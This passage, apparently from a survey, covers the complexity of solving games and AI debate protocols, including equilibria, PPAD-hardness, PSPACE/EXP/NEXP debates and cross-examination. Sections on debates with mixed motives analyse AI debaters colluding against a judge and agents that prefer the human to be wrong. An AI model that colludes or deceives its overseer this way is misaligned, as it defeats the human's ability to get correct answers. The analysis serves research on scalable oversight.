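It also counts the satisfying assignments, and so does the algorithm Anthropic published. Both can therefore decide in less than fully exponential time whether the team in the clause game can always win.

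This speedup doesn't carry over to every NP-complete game. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not help with Subset Sum, the source of the hard pure-strategy games in the previous section. The best algorithms for Subset Sum still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps, and translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The same obstacle could arise in translating team games. Speeding up all of NP through such translations would require solving 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, far faster than the new algorithms do.

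Some finer results about team games have lost their support because the hypothesis they relied on is false. In May 2026, Carminati and colleagues used the hypothesis to argue that no algorithm solves one-player games with imperfect recall in time $2^{o(k)}$ times a polynomial in the size of the game. This would make the exponential dependence on $k$ in their own algorithm unavoidable. The conclusion may still be correct, since, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

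Carminati and colleagues' other lower bound rests on a weaker assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. This is the assumption that, for any function $f$, no algorithm running in time $f(k)$ times a polynomial in the size of a network can find $k$ points in it that are all connected to one another. If the assumption holds, no algorithm solves one-player games with imperfect recall in time $f(k)$ times a polynomial in the size of the tree, and the number of actions $b$ can't in general be removed from the base of the exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, so the hypothesis's refutation removes a reason to believe the assumption but doesn't show that it is false.

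## Games whose players are not strict opponents

The players so far have either shared a payoff, like the picker and the setter, or had exactly opposed payoffs, like the shooter and the keeper. In most conflicts, the players' interests are only partly opposed. Two debaters, for example, may each want to win while both want the debate to end quickly. Game theorists call such games general-sum. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in them, even when there are only two players, neither forgets anything, and the whole payoff matrix is given.

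### What the zero-sum assumption supplies

Suppose two debaters each choose one of two topics without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same topic, both score, and the one who knows it better scores more. If they choose different topics, neither scores. Each cell gives debater 1's payoff, then debater 2's.

| Debater 1's topic | Debater 2 picks A | Debater 2 picks B |
| --- | --- | --- |
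| A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has three equilibria. Both debaters can pick A, both can pick B, or debater 1 can pick A with probability 2/3 while debater 2 picks it with probability 1/3.

In a zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so the game has a single value. In this game, debater 1 gets 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on the equilibrium.

Optimal strategies in a zero-sum game are also interchangeable, because any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. In the topic game, however, if debater 1 plays A from one equilibrium and debater 2 plays B from another, they earn nothing, so a debater who knows all three equilibria still doesn't know what to play.

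Finally, linear programming no longer finds an equilibrium. Debater 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3 by picking A with probability 1/3, and debater 2 can guarantee the same by picking A with probability 2/3. A linear program finds each of these maxmin strategies, but they don't form an equilibrium, since debater 1 could get 4/3 by always picking A. No linear program can have exactly the equilibria as its solutions, because the average of two solutions to a linear program is always a solution. If we average the first two equilibria, both debaters pick A with probability 1/2, and debater 1 would then do better by always picking A.

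John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. His proof uses a theorem about fixed points of continuous functions, which guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it.

### Following a path to an equilibrium

In an equilibrium of a two-player matrix game, every action is either unused or a best reply. The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 drops this requirement for one action and follows the pairs of lotteries that still meet it for all the others. Unless the game has certain ties, these pairs form paths that never branch. Every end of a path is an equilibrium, except for one artificial starting point where every action has probability zero. The path from that point must therefore lead to an equilibrium.

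If we drop the requirement for debater 1's action A in the topic game, the path from the artificial point leads to the equilibrium where both debaters pick A. Another path joins the other two equilibria, starting from the one where both pick B. Debater 1 moves probability to A until it reaches 2/3, where debater 2 becomes willing to switch. Debater 2 then moves probability to A until it reaches 1/3, where A becomes as good a reply as B for debater 1. Path ends come in pairs, and all but the artificial point are equilibria, so a game without such ties has an odd number of equilibria.

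These paths can be exponentially long. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD to capture problems of this kind. Its standard problem is End-of-a-Line, which Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, states in terms of two Boolean circuits, $S$ for "successor" and $P$ for "predecessor". Each takes a string of $m$ bits and outputs another. An arrow leads from $x$ to a different string $y$ if $S(x) = y$ and $P(y) = x$, so no string has more than one arrow in or one arrow out. The all-zeros string has no arrow in. The task is to find a string $x$ with

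$$P(S(x)) \neq x \quad\text{or}\quad S(P(x)) \neq x \neq 0^m,$$

which means the end of some line or the start of another one.

A solution must exist, because the line from the all-zeros string has to stop somewhere. But with 100 bits there are more than $10^{30}$ strings, and walking along the line could take nearly that many steps. A problem is in PPAD if it reduces to End-of-a-Line.

Finding an equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard, because one always exists. Suppose a reduction turned every 3-SAT formula into a game, and every equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the answer "unsatisfiable". Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of unsatisfiability, namely an equilibrium of its game, so NP would equal coNP. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, since PPAD problems could be solvable in polynomial time even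 if P differs from NP.

### Why equilibria are as hard as any path problem

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium to within an exponentially small error is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) reports that two groups soon extended this result to three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two players in 2006.

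The proofs first turn the lines into a continuous function $f$ from a cube to itself. Near a line, $f$ moves points along it, and elsewhere it moves them in a default direction, so a point can stay approximately in place only near the end of a line. The proofs then build a game whose equilibria are the fixed points of $f$. In a construction Rubinstein describes, Alice picks a point $x$ and wants it to be close to Bob's point $y$, while Bob wants $y$ to be close to $f(x)$. Both are satisfied only when $x = y = f(x)$. In a matrix game, the players' probabilities represent the coordinates of the points, and small groups of actions serve as arithmetic gates that compute $f$.

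The same hardness applies to trees, because any two-player matrix game can be turned into a tree of about the same size by having one player move first and hiding that move from the other. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, explains why two-player trees with perfect recall are no harder than matrix games. In the sequence form, the equilibrium condition is again that each sequence is either unused or part of a best reply. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed that a path-following algorithm like Lemke–Howson works on this form, so the problem is in PPAD and, given the hardness above, PPAD-complete.

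Three players bring a new difficulty. With two players, the probabilities that make one player indifferent between two actions solve a linear equation, since only the opponent's probabilities appear in it. With three, the equation multiplies the probabilities of the two other players, and all equilibria may be irrational. A solver can then aim for one of two things, which turn out to be quite different:

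- It can look for an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, which is a PPAD-complete problem for trees with perfect recall, however many players there are.
- A strategy profile may instead have to lie within a distance $\delta$ of an actual equilibrium. Finding such a profile is complete for a class called FIXP$_a$, which covers approximating fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima.

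Etessami notes that an $\epsilon$-equilibrium may be far from any actual equilibrium unless $\epsilon$ is so small that writing it down takes exponentially many digits. Etessami also proves that both results still hold when the equilibrium must respond sensibly to opponents' mistakes, so ruling out foolish moves like the wrong guess about the ace of spades doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class.

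### Some equilibrium or the best one

Since equilibria can differ in value, one might want the one with the highest total payoff. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player matrix game has an equilibrium above a given total is NP-complete. A later construction by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a formula with $n$ variables, and let each player name a literal, a variable or a clause, or say "stop". The payoffs are as follows:

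- Two literals that don't contradict each other earn $n-1$ each.
- A variable or clause earns $n$ against a literal that doesn't belong to it, and 0 against one that does.
- "Stop" earns $n-1$ against anything else and a tiny positive amount against "stop".
- Everything else earns 0 against "stop" and $n-4$ in all remaining cases.

Both players saying "stop" is always an equilibrium, but it earns them almost nothing. To earn $n-1$ each, they must name only literals that never contradict each other. If a player uses the literals of some variable with total probability $q$, the opponent could earn $n(1-q)$ by naming that variable. In equilibrium this cannot exceed $n-1$, so $q$ is at least $1/n$ for each of the $n$ variables, and therefore exactly $1/n$. By the same calculation, every clause must contain a literal that the player uses, so these literals form a satisfying assignment. Deciding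 whether the game has such a good equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, even though finding some equilibrium is trivial.

With three or more players, the threshold question is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) proves that this remains true for trees with perfect recall and chance moves.

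### Approximate equilibria after the refutation

Allowing a constant error makes the problem easier. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003, with a sampling argument like the one for large answer sets, that every two-player game with $N$ actions per player has an $\epsilon$-equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly at random from a list of $O(\log N/\epsilon^2)$ actions, which may include repeats. A solver can try all pairs of lists in time $N^{O(\log N/\epsilon^2)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The best polynomial-time guarantee for two players is an $\epsilon$ of about 0.31, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

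Rubinstein proved that for some constant $\epsilon$ the list-trying method is nearly optimal, assuming ETH for PPAD, which states that solving End-of-a-Line with circuits of total size $n$ takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $n$ by a factor polynomial in $\log n$. Rubinstein's reduction produces a game with $N = 2^{n^{1/2+o(1)}}$ actions. Since $n$ is roughly $(\log N)^2$, a lower bound of about $2^n$ on the time to solve End-of-a-Line implies a lower bound of about $N^{\log N}$ for the game.

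The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, but the refutation does affect End-of-a-Line. Asking for a string with $P(S(x)) \neq x$ amounts to asking for a satisfying assignment of a formula about as long as the circuits. The new algorithms therefore also speed up End-of-a-Line, reducing the exponent by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{\log n}$, which would contradict a version of the hypothesis without the tilde. Deng and colleagues point out that ETH for PPAD already allows savings of this size. Rubinstein's bound therefore survives, as do others that rest on the same assumption:

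- Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, shows that trying all lists is still nearly optimal as $\epsilon$ shrinks with the size of the game. The proof also assumes "PCP for PPAD", a conjecture that it is hard to satisfy even most of a PPAD problem's local conditions approximately. An OpenAI preprint reports a proof of this conjecture, as Deng and colleagues note.
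- Deng and colleagues show that for every $\epsilon$ below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an $\epsilon$-equilibrium.

Bounds that assumed the original hypothesis are no longer supported in their exact form. For example, *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) used that hypothesis to show that finding an $\epsilon$-equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff takes time $N^{\tilde\Omega(\log N)}$, for suitable $\epsilon$ below 1/8.

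A slightly weaker version can probably be recovered. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\epsilon}}$ for any constant $\epsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis. The paper's examples don't include equilibria, but its general theorem covers reductions that turn a formula of length $L$ into a game with about $2^{\sqrt L}$ actions. For such a reduction, the theorem rules out running times of $N^{(\log N)^{1-\epsilon}}$ if the hypothesis is true. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis were also false, ETH for PPAD would be false too, by the translation into a formula described above.

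### Correlated equilibria in trees

The debaters in the topic game could do better with a mediator who tosses a coin and tells both to pick A or both to pick B. Neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys, and each gets 3/2 on average. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint plan from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part, and no player can gain by departing from the advice if the others follow it.

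In a matrix game, let $p(a,c)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends $a$ to player 1 and $c$ to player 2. Player 1 obeys if, for all actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_c p(a,c)\,\big[u_1(b,c) - u_1(a,c)\big] \le 0.$$

These conditions and the corresponding ones for player 2 are linear in $p$, so a linear program can find even the best correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. In a tree, however, $a$ and $b$ are complete plans, and there are exponentially many of them.

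Von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed a way around this in 2008. In their extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. In the older version, now called the normal-form correlated equilibrium, each player learns their whole plan at the start. Revealing the moves later gives players less information to exploit, so more distributions qualify as equilibria. Finding an extensive-form correlated equilibrium takes polynomial time. The table gives the complexity for trees with perfect recall.

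| Type of equilibrium | Finding one | Deciding whether one exceeds a given total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash, two players | PPAD-complete | NP-complete |
| Nash, three or more players | PPAD-complete for an $\epsilon$-equilibrium | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |
| Correlated, whole plan at the start | In PPAD | EXP-hard |
| Correlated, one move at a time | Polynomial time | NP-complete; polynomial time for two players without chance moves |

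Whether a normal-form correlated equilibrium is easy to find has been an open question since at least 2008. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) showed that finding one is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Its algorithm first finds a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium. It then selects a short list of joint plans that preserves every player's gain from every deviation, and uses a linear program to find exact probabilities for that list. In a tree with $N$ leaves, the list has at most $1 + N(N-1)$ joint plans. For two players, finding an equilibrium within certain limits on the length of the list is PPAD-complete, but an algorithm might avoid this difficulty by using longer lists or describing the distribution in some other way.

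*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar obstacle in a broader class of games, where each strategy is a point in a polytope, a bounded region defined by linear inequalities. In these games, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the output must list polynomially many joint strategies and the error must be small enough. For game trees and a constant error, polynomial-time methods exist, but their running time grows too quickly as the error shrinks for them to give exact answers.

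The best normal-form correlated equilibrium is far harder to find. Florian Horn proved in 2026 that the threshold question is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. A year earlier, Cheval and colleagues had proved the weaker result that it is PSPACE-hard, for games with any number of players. This reverses the situation in matrix games, where the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium.

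### Perfect information and commitment

Backward induction still works when every player can see all earlier moves. At each position, the player to move takes the branch that is best for them, and the solver passes the resulting list of payoffs, one per player, up to the previous position. This finds an equilibrium in time linear in the size of the game tree, for any number of players, with or without chance moves. Alpha-beta pruning doesn't carry over in general, because it relies on player 2 choosing the reply that hurts player 1 most, and player 2 may now prefer a reply that helps both.

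Another easy case arises when one player, the leader, can announce a strategy and be trusted to follow it. The other player, the follower, then chooses a best reply. In a zero-sum game this gains nothing over equilibrium play, by the minimax theorem, but in a general-sum game it can gain a lot. Lecture slides from Duke University give this example, with the leader choosing the row:

| Leader's action | Follower picks left | Follower picks right |
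| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader always prefers "up", the follower replies "left" and the leader gets 2. Committing to "down" makes the follower pick "right" and gives the leader 3. Committing to a fair coin toss between the rows makes the follower indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower picks "right". The usual definition breaks ties in the leader's favour, since a tiny shift towards "down" would make "right" strictly better. For each of the follower's actions, a solver uses a linear program to find the leader's best lottery over the rows among those that make that action a best reply. The best of these lotteries is the optimal commitment, so finding it takes polynomial time, even though finding a Nash equilibrium of the same matrix may not.

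*Computing optimal strategies to commit to in extensive-form games* (Letchford and Conitzer, 2010) gives polynomial-time algorithms for two-player game trees with perfect information and no chance moves, and shows that chance moves or hidden information can make the problem NP-hard. When the leader commits to a pure strategy in the polynomial-time case, the leader chooses a leaf, promises the moves that lead to it, and threatens to hold the follower to the lowest possible payoff if the follower leaves the path. Backward induction can compute these lowest payoffs. The follower stays on the path if no departure gives a higher payoff than the chosen leaf. The solver checks this condition for each leaf and, among the leaves that meet it, keeps the one that is best for the leader. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) extends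 the polynomial-time result to games where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, as in feature debate, provided that strategies can use a limited memory of past play.

### Debates with mixed motives

If the debaters' payoffs always sum to within $\delta$ of 0, the methods for zero-sum games still find a $2\delta$-equilibrium in polynomial time. We solve the debate as if debater 2's payoff were exactly the negative of debater 1's. Debater 1 can't gain by deviating from the solution. A deviation by debater 2 can't lower debater 1's payoff, so it can raise debater 2's payoff only by raising the sum of the payoffs, which can rise by at most $2\delta$.

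This is reassuring about how hard it is to compute good play, but less so about whether the verdict will be correct. In Sornwanee's model, agents that only slightly prefer the human to be wrong can all end up giving the wrong answer.

If the payoffs are far from opposed, backward induction still solves each argumentation game, although ties can now affect the result. The answering game becomes a general-sum matrix game, and finding an equilibrium of it is PPAD-complete in general. A random speaking order still makes the game symmetric, but Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas that the problem is PPAD-complete even for symmetric two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. If the debaters instead answer in turn and see each other's answers, the whole debate has perfect information and backward induction solves it.

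Collusion can't benefit both debaters when their payoffs are exactly opposed, as in prover-estimator debate, because whatever one gains the other loses. With other payoffs, whether they collude can depend on whether they can enforce an agreement. Suppose each debater's case has a flaw that the other could expose. If both keep quiet, each gets 1. If only one exposes a flaw, that debater gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both do, each gets 0. Exposing the flaw is better whatever the other debater does, so without an enforceable agreement no mediator can persuade them both to stay quiet, and both flaws are exposed in every correlated equilibrium.

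The results on correlated equilibria apply to debates where collusion is stable without enforcement. Finding the collusive scheme with the highest payoff is NP-hard if the debaters receive instructions move by move and the game has chance moves, and EXP-hard in general if they agree on complete plans at the start. This hardness offers a judge little protection, because the debaters need only a scheme with a higher payoff than honest debate.

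Debaters are a team if they can make binding agreements, or if they are copies of one model that cares only about their total payoff. Against a fixed judge, a team that shares all its information faces a one-player game, which backward induction solves in linear time. The team faces the NP-hard problem of the clause game only if its members hold private evidence that they can't share.

A judge with its own aims turns the debate into a three-player game. The judge sees the dialogue but not the world, so the game lacks perfect information even if the debaters see everything. If all three players have perfect recall, finding an $\epsilon$-equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, by Etessami's results.

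Alternatively, the judge can announce a rule for deciding debates and stick to it. Once the rule is fixed, the judge is again part of the game's rules, and if the debaters' payoffs are opposed, they play an ordinary zero-sum debate. Predicting how the rule will perform is then no harder than solving that debate, unless it has several equilibria, in which case the prediction also depends on which one the debaters choose. Choosing the best rule is a commitment problem with hidden information and two followers, the debaters. Such problems are NP-hard in general even with one follower.

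## Games given by their rules

A debate of ten statements, each with twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, has $10{,}000^{200} = 10^{800}$ possible transcripts. Its rules might fit on a page, but no computer could store its tree, so an algorithm that takes time linear in the size of the tree is useless. The relevant measure is how much work a solver needs relative to the length of the rules. Below, the rules are a program that determines in polynomial time who moves, what they see and who has won. Games last polynomially many moves unless stated otherwise.

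### Debate and polynomial memory

Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question $q$ is "yes", Bob argues that it is "no", and both see every statement. After $m$ statements of $\ell$ bits each, a polynomial-time judge $H$ outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. Both $m$ and $\ell$ are polynomial in the length of $q$. Alice can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_m)=1,$$

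which means that she has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. A debate decides a type of question if Alice can force a win whenever the answer is "yes" and Bob can whenever it is "no".

Debates of this kind can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) credits this theorem to Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer, who published it in 1981. Irving and colleagues applied it to AI debate in 2018.

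One half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough to find the winner. A solver can run backward induction as a depth-first search. It tries a first statement, then a reply, and so on to the end, where it runs the judge. It then erases the last statement and tries the next one. For each turn, it keeps one bit that records whether the player to move has found a winning statement yet. At any moment, it stores only one transcript, these $m$ bits and the memory the judge uses, which is a polynomial amount in total. In the ten-statement debate, a transcript takes about 350 bytes, but the search would still have to run the judge up to $10^{800}$ times.

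The other half shows that a debate can settle every PSPACE question. Take any algorithm that answers such a question with $s$ bits of memory, including the record of where it is in its program. Its memory can be in at most $2^s$ states. If it runs for longer than $2^s$ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop, so any "yes" must come within $2^s$ steps. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice claims that the algorithm gets from its starting state to "yes" within $2^s$ steps, and writes down the contents of its memory at the halfway point.
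2. Bob picks the half of the computation that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes down the contents of the memory halfway through that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until a single step is left.
4. The judge checks that step.

If the answer is "yes", Alice can tell the truth throughout, so both halves are always correct. If the answer is "no", at least one half is wrong whatever midpoint Alice invents, so Bob can keep the debate on a false claim until the judge sees the faulty step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches the same procedure. An algorithm with 1,000 bits of memory can run for about $10^{301}$ steps, but the debate takes only 1,000 rounds.

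Irving and colleagues use halving to count the prime numbers below $2^n$. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. For 100-bit numbers this takes about 100 rounds.

The same construction shows that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula is the simplest form of debate, in which each statement sets one yes-or-no variable and the judge evaluates a logical formula. Alice sets the variables marked $\exists$ and Bob sets those marked $\forall$. For example, $\forall x\,\exists y\,(x \neq y)$ is true because Alice sees $x$ before choosing $y$. With the order reversed, $\exists y\,\forall x\,(x \neq y)$ is false. In the halving debate, the bits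 of Alice's midpoints become $\exists$ variables, Bob's choices become $\forall$ variables, and the judge's check becomes the formula.

The number of statements has to grow with the length of the question. With no statements, the judge can settle only questions in P. One statement by Alice gives NP, a statement and a reply give $\Sigma_2^P$, and each further statement moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

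The theorem shows that a judge limited to polynomial-time checks can learn the answer to any PSPACE question from two perfect debaters, so working out how perfect debaters would play is PSPACE-hard. If a polynomial-time algorithm could find the winner of every debate, the judge could run it and wouldn't need the debaters. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, since they don't expect trained models to answer every question in PSPACE.

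Both conclusions assume that PSPACE is larger than P, which nobody has proved. If the two were equal, perfect play would be feasible and a polynomial-time judge would learn nothing new from it. *year in review 2025* describes Ryan Williams's recent proof that any computation of $t$ steps can be redone with about $\sqrt{t\log t}$ memory. Reducing the square root to an arbitrarily small power of $t$ would prove that P and PSPACE differ.

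In theory, the judge doesn't need a second debater. Feigenbaum describes games in which coin tosses replace all of Bob's statements, and these games also decide exactly the questions in PSPACE. This remains true when Alice must win at least two thirds of the time if she is right and can win at most one third of the time if she is wrong. But the proof of this stronger result involves rewriting the judge's check as a polynomial and evaluating it at numbers other than 0 and 1, which is impossible if the check is a person's opinion. The halving debate avoids this problem because the judge only has to carry out the check.

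### Judges who read only a few bits

In 1995, Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor proved that a judge can settle any PSPACE question by reading a constant number of bits of a debate's transcript, however long it is. The judge chooses which bits to read by tossing on the order of $\log n$ coins, where $n$ is the length of the question. If the answer is "yes", Alice can always win, and if it is "no", Bob can win with probability at least 2/3. A few bits are enough because the debaters write their statements in a redundant code, which makes errors show up in many places.

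This result also shows that some approximate answers are as hard to find as exact ones. Suppose a quantified Boolean formula has a list of three-literal clauses after its quantifiers, and Alice wants to make as many clauses true as she can. For some constant factor, it is PSPACE-hard to estimate within that factor how many she can guarantee.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues study judges who toss no coins. Alice first writes out the judge's entire check as a circuit, giving the value of every gate. Bob then names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, the value Alice gave for it and the values of its inputs. If the circuit has $M$ gates, this takes

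$$\log_2 M + 3$$

bits, or 33 bits for a check with a billion gates. Judges who read on the order of $\log n$ bits can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the addition of a polynomially long hint that depends only on the length of the question.

Such a judge can't succeed by reading much less. The value of each bit determines which of two places the judge reads next, so a judge who reads $k$ bits per debate can look at fewer than $2^k$ places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, $k$ must be at least about $\log_2 n$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that coin tosses can lower this minimum by at most about three bits. The 1995 result is consistent with this because it counts only the bits read from the transcript, not those read from the question.

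The judge saves time but the debaters do more work, since Alice has to write down a billion values for the judge to read 33 bits. Optimal play is also no easier to compute. These debates still settle every PSPACE question, so they are PSPACE-hard to solve, and their infeasibility is again conditional. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to experiments to test whether debates between real language models need as few bits as the theory predicts.

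### Debates without a length limit

Halving works because Alice can write down the algorithm's whole memory as it stands at any step. An algorithm that runs for exponential time may use an exponential amount of memory, which is too much for her to write down at the midpoint. She and Bob can still settle what the algorithm does if the debate is allowed to last exponentially long.

A computation can be written as a table with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. Because the computation is local, the content of a cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Alice claims that a certain cell in the last row contains "yes", and states what the three cells above it contain. Bob picks one of the three, Alice states the contents of the three cells above that one, and they continue until they reach the first row, where the judge checks Alice's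 claims against the question. If Alice's claim about a cell is false, at least one of her claims about the three cells above it must be false, so Bob can always follow the error up to the first row.

At each turn, the judge needs to remember only one cell's position and claimed content, but the number of turns equals the number of rows in the table, which may be $2^n$. Such debates decide exactly the questions in EXP. They resemble board games with simple positions and very long play. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an $n \times n$ board is EXP-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for checkers a few years later.

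Chess on an $n \times n$ board can be solved in exponential time because each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, which allows at most $13^{n^2}$ arrangements. A solver can list all positions, mark each checkmate as a win for the player who delivered it, and then repeatedly mark positions from which one side can force play into a position already marked as a win for that side. It stops when a pass adds no marks, and the unmarked positions are draws.

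P provably differs from EXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can play perfect chess on boards of every size. The same proof shows that any algorithm for an EXP-hard game needs at least $2^{n^c}$ steps on some inputs, for some constant $c > 0$.

A length limit removes this guarantee. If a game of chess ends in a draw after polynomially many moves, a depth-first search solves it with polynomial memory. The same is true of the version of Go with limited turns that Irving and colleagues give as an example of a PSPACE game. Tournament chess has such a rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

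### Questions in private

A judge can also decide any problem in EXP with a debate of polynomial length by questioning the debaters in private. In a refereed game, the debaters send messages to the judge, who chooses how much of each message to pass on. The judge may toss coins, and the debaters may randomize their strategies. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) asked how the power of such games depends on what the debaters see and remember.

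If both debaters have perfect recall, refereed games decide exactly the questions in EXP. A computer can solve one in exponential time by writing out the game tree, which has exponentially many positions, and solving the linear program from the sequence form. Depth-first search no longer works when information sets join different branches of the tree. The games are also EXP-hard, even when each player makes a single move, as in matrix games given by circuits. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can find their exact value.

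An exact value may be of little use to a judge, though. Suppose Alice can win with probability 1/2 if the answer is "yes" and $1/2 - 2^{-100}$ if it is "no". A judge would need to watch about $2^{200}$ debates to tell these apart. Feigenbaum and colleagues left open what happens if Alice can win at least two thirds of the time when the answer is "yes" and at most one third when it is "no". In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that these games still decide exactly the questions in EXP with polynomially many rounds of private questions, but only those in PSPACE with a single round.

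Even estimating the value of a refereed game to within 0.1 is therefore EXP-hard, and so provably infeasible. By questioning perfect debaters privately, a polynomial-time judge can provably get answers that no polynomial-time algorithm could find. Nobody has proved this for public debate, since P might equal PSPACE.

### Forgetting and exponentially long proofs

If one side can forget, the judge can make it commit to a proof too long for anyone to read. In the clause game, for example, a picker names a literal and a setter assigns a value to its variable. Suppose the formula has $2^n$ clauses, and a short program produces any of them on request. The rules of the game are then short, but the setter's strategy is an assignment to exponentially many variables. The team is certain to win if and only if that assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NEXP-complete.

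This commitment is needed when an exponentially long computation also involves guesses. In the debate about a table of cells, the algorithm's steps were fixed, so each cell had only one correct content. If the algorithm may guess, as in NEXP, a cell can have different contents in different runs. Without the commitment, Alice could defend one cell with one set of guesses and another cell with a different set, even if no single set works for both.

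According to Feigenbaum, refereed games decide exactly the questions in NEXP if Alice's side can forget and Bob's has perfect recall. If only Bob's side can forget, they decide exactly those in coNEXP, the class with "yes" and "no" swapped. Both results hold for exact and approximate values. The approximate version needs a more careful game than the one with clauses, because an assignment might fail only one clause in $2^n$, which a random check would almost certainly miss. As in the debates where the judge reads few bits, the team instead answers from a redundant encoding of the assignment, which spreads any error widely.

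Infeasibility is again proved outright, because P differs from both NEXP and coNEXP. The known general algorithms for such games are even slower, taking time doubly exponential in the length of the rules. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes this only slightly. Computational Complexity reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that an ordinary algorithm can now simulate $T$ steps of guessing and checking in time

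$$2^{O\left(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T}\right)}.$$

For $T = 2^n$, this is still doubly exponential.

### Cross-examination

A debate can use this kind of forgetting if one of the debaters can be copied. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced cross-examination in *Writeup*, a report on work at OpenAI in late 2019, after running debates between people about physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters often won by using words ambiguously. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub it floats in overflows. This debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice if challenged on whether the displacement increases, and the ice and the air together if challenged on whether the water overflows. The honest debater had too little space to explain the trick to the judge.

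Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge the answer. The copy has no access to what came later, so its answer can't depend on which meaning is now convenient. With a machine learning system, this only requires running the same model on the earlier part of the transcript. For people, Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two in which one member leaves the room and later answers from the transcript up to the relevant point, though they hadn't yet tested this.

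They state that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A simple protocol shows why. Suppose the question is whether an exponentially long computation that can guess at any step has a run that ends in "yes".

1. Alice claims that such a run exists. Its table is far too large for her to write down.
2. Bob names one cell of the table. Alice states the content of that cell and of the three cells above it.
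3. The judge checks that the four contents fit together under the rules of the computation, and, where they apply, that they agree with the question and with the claimed result.
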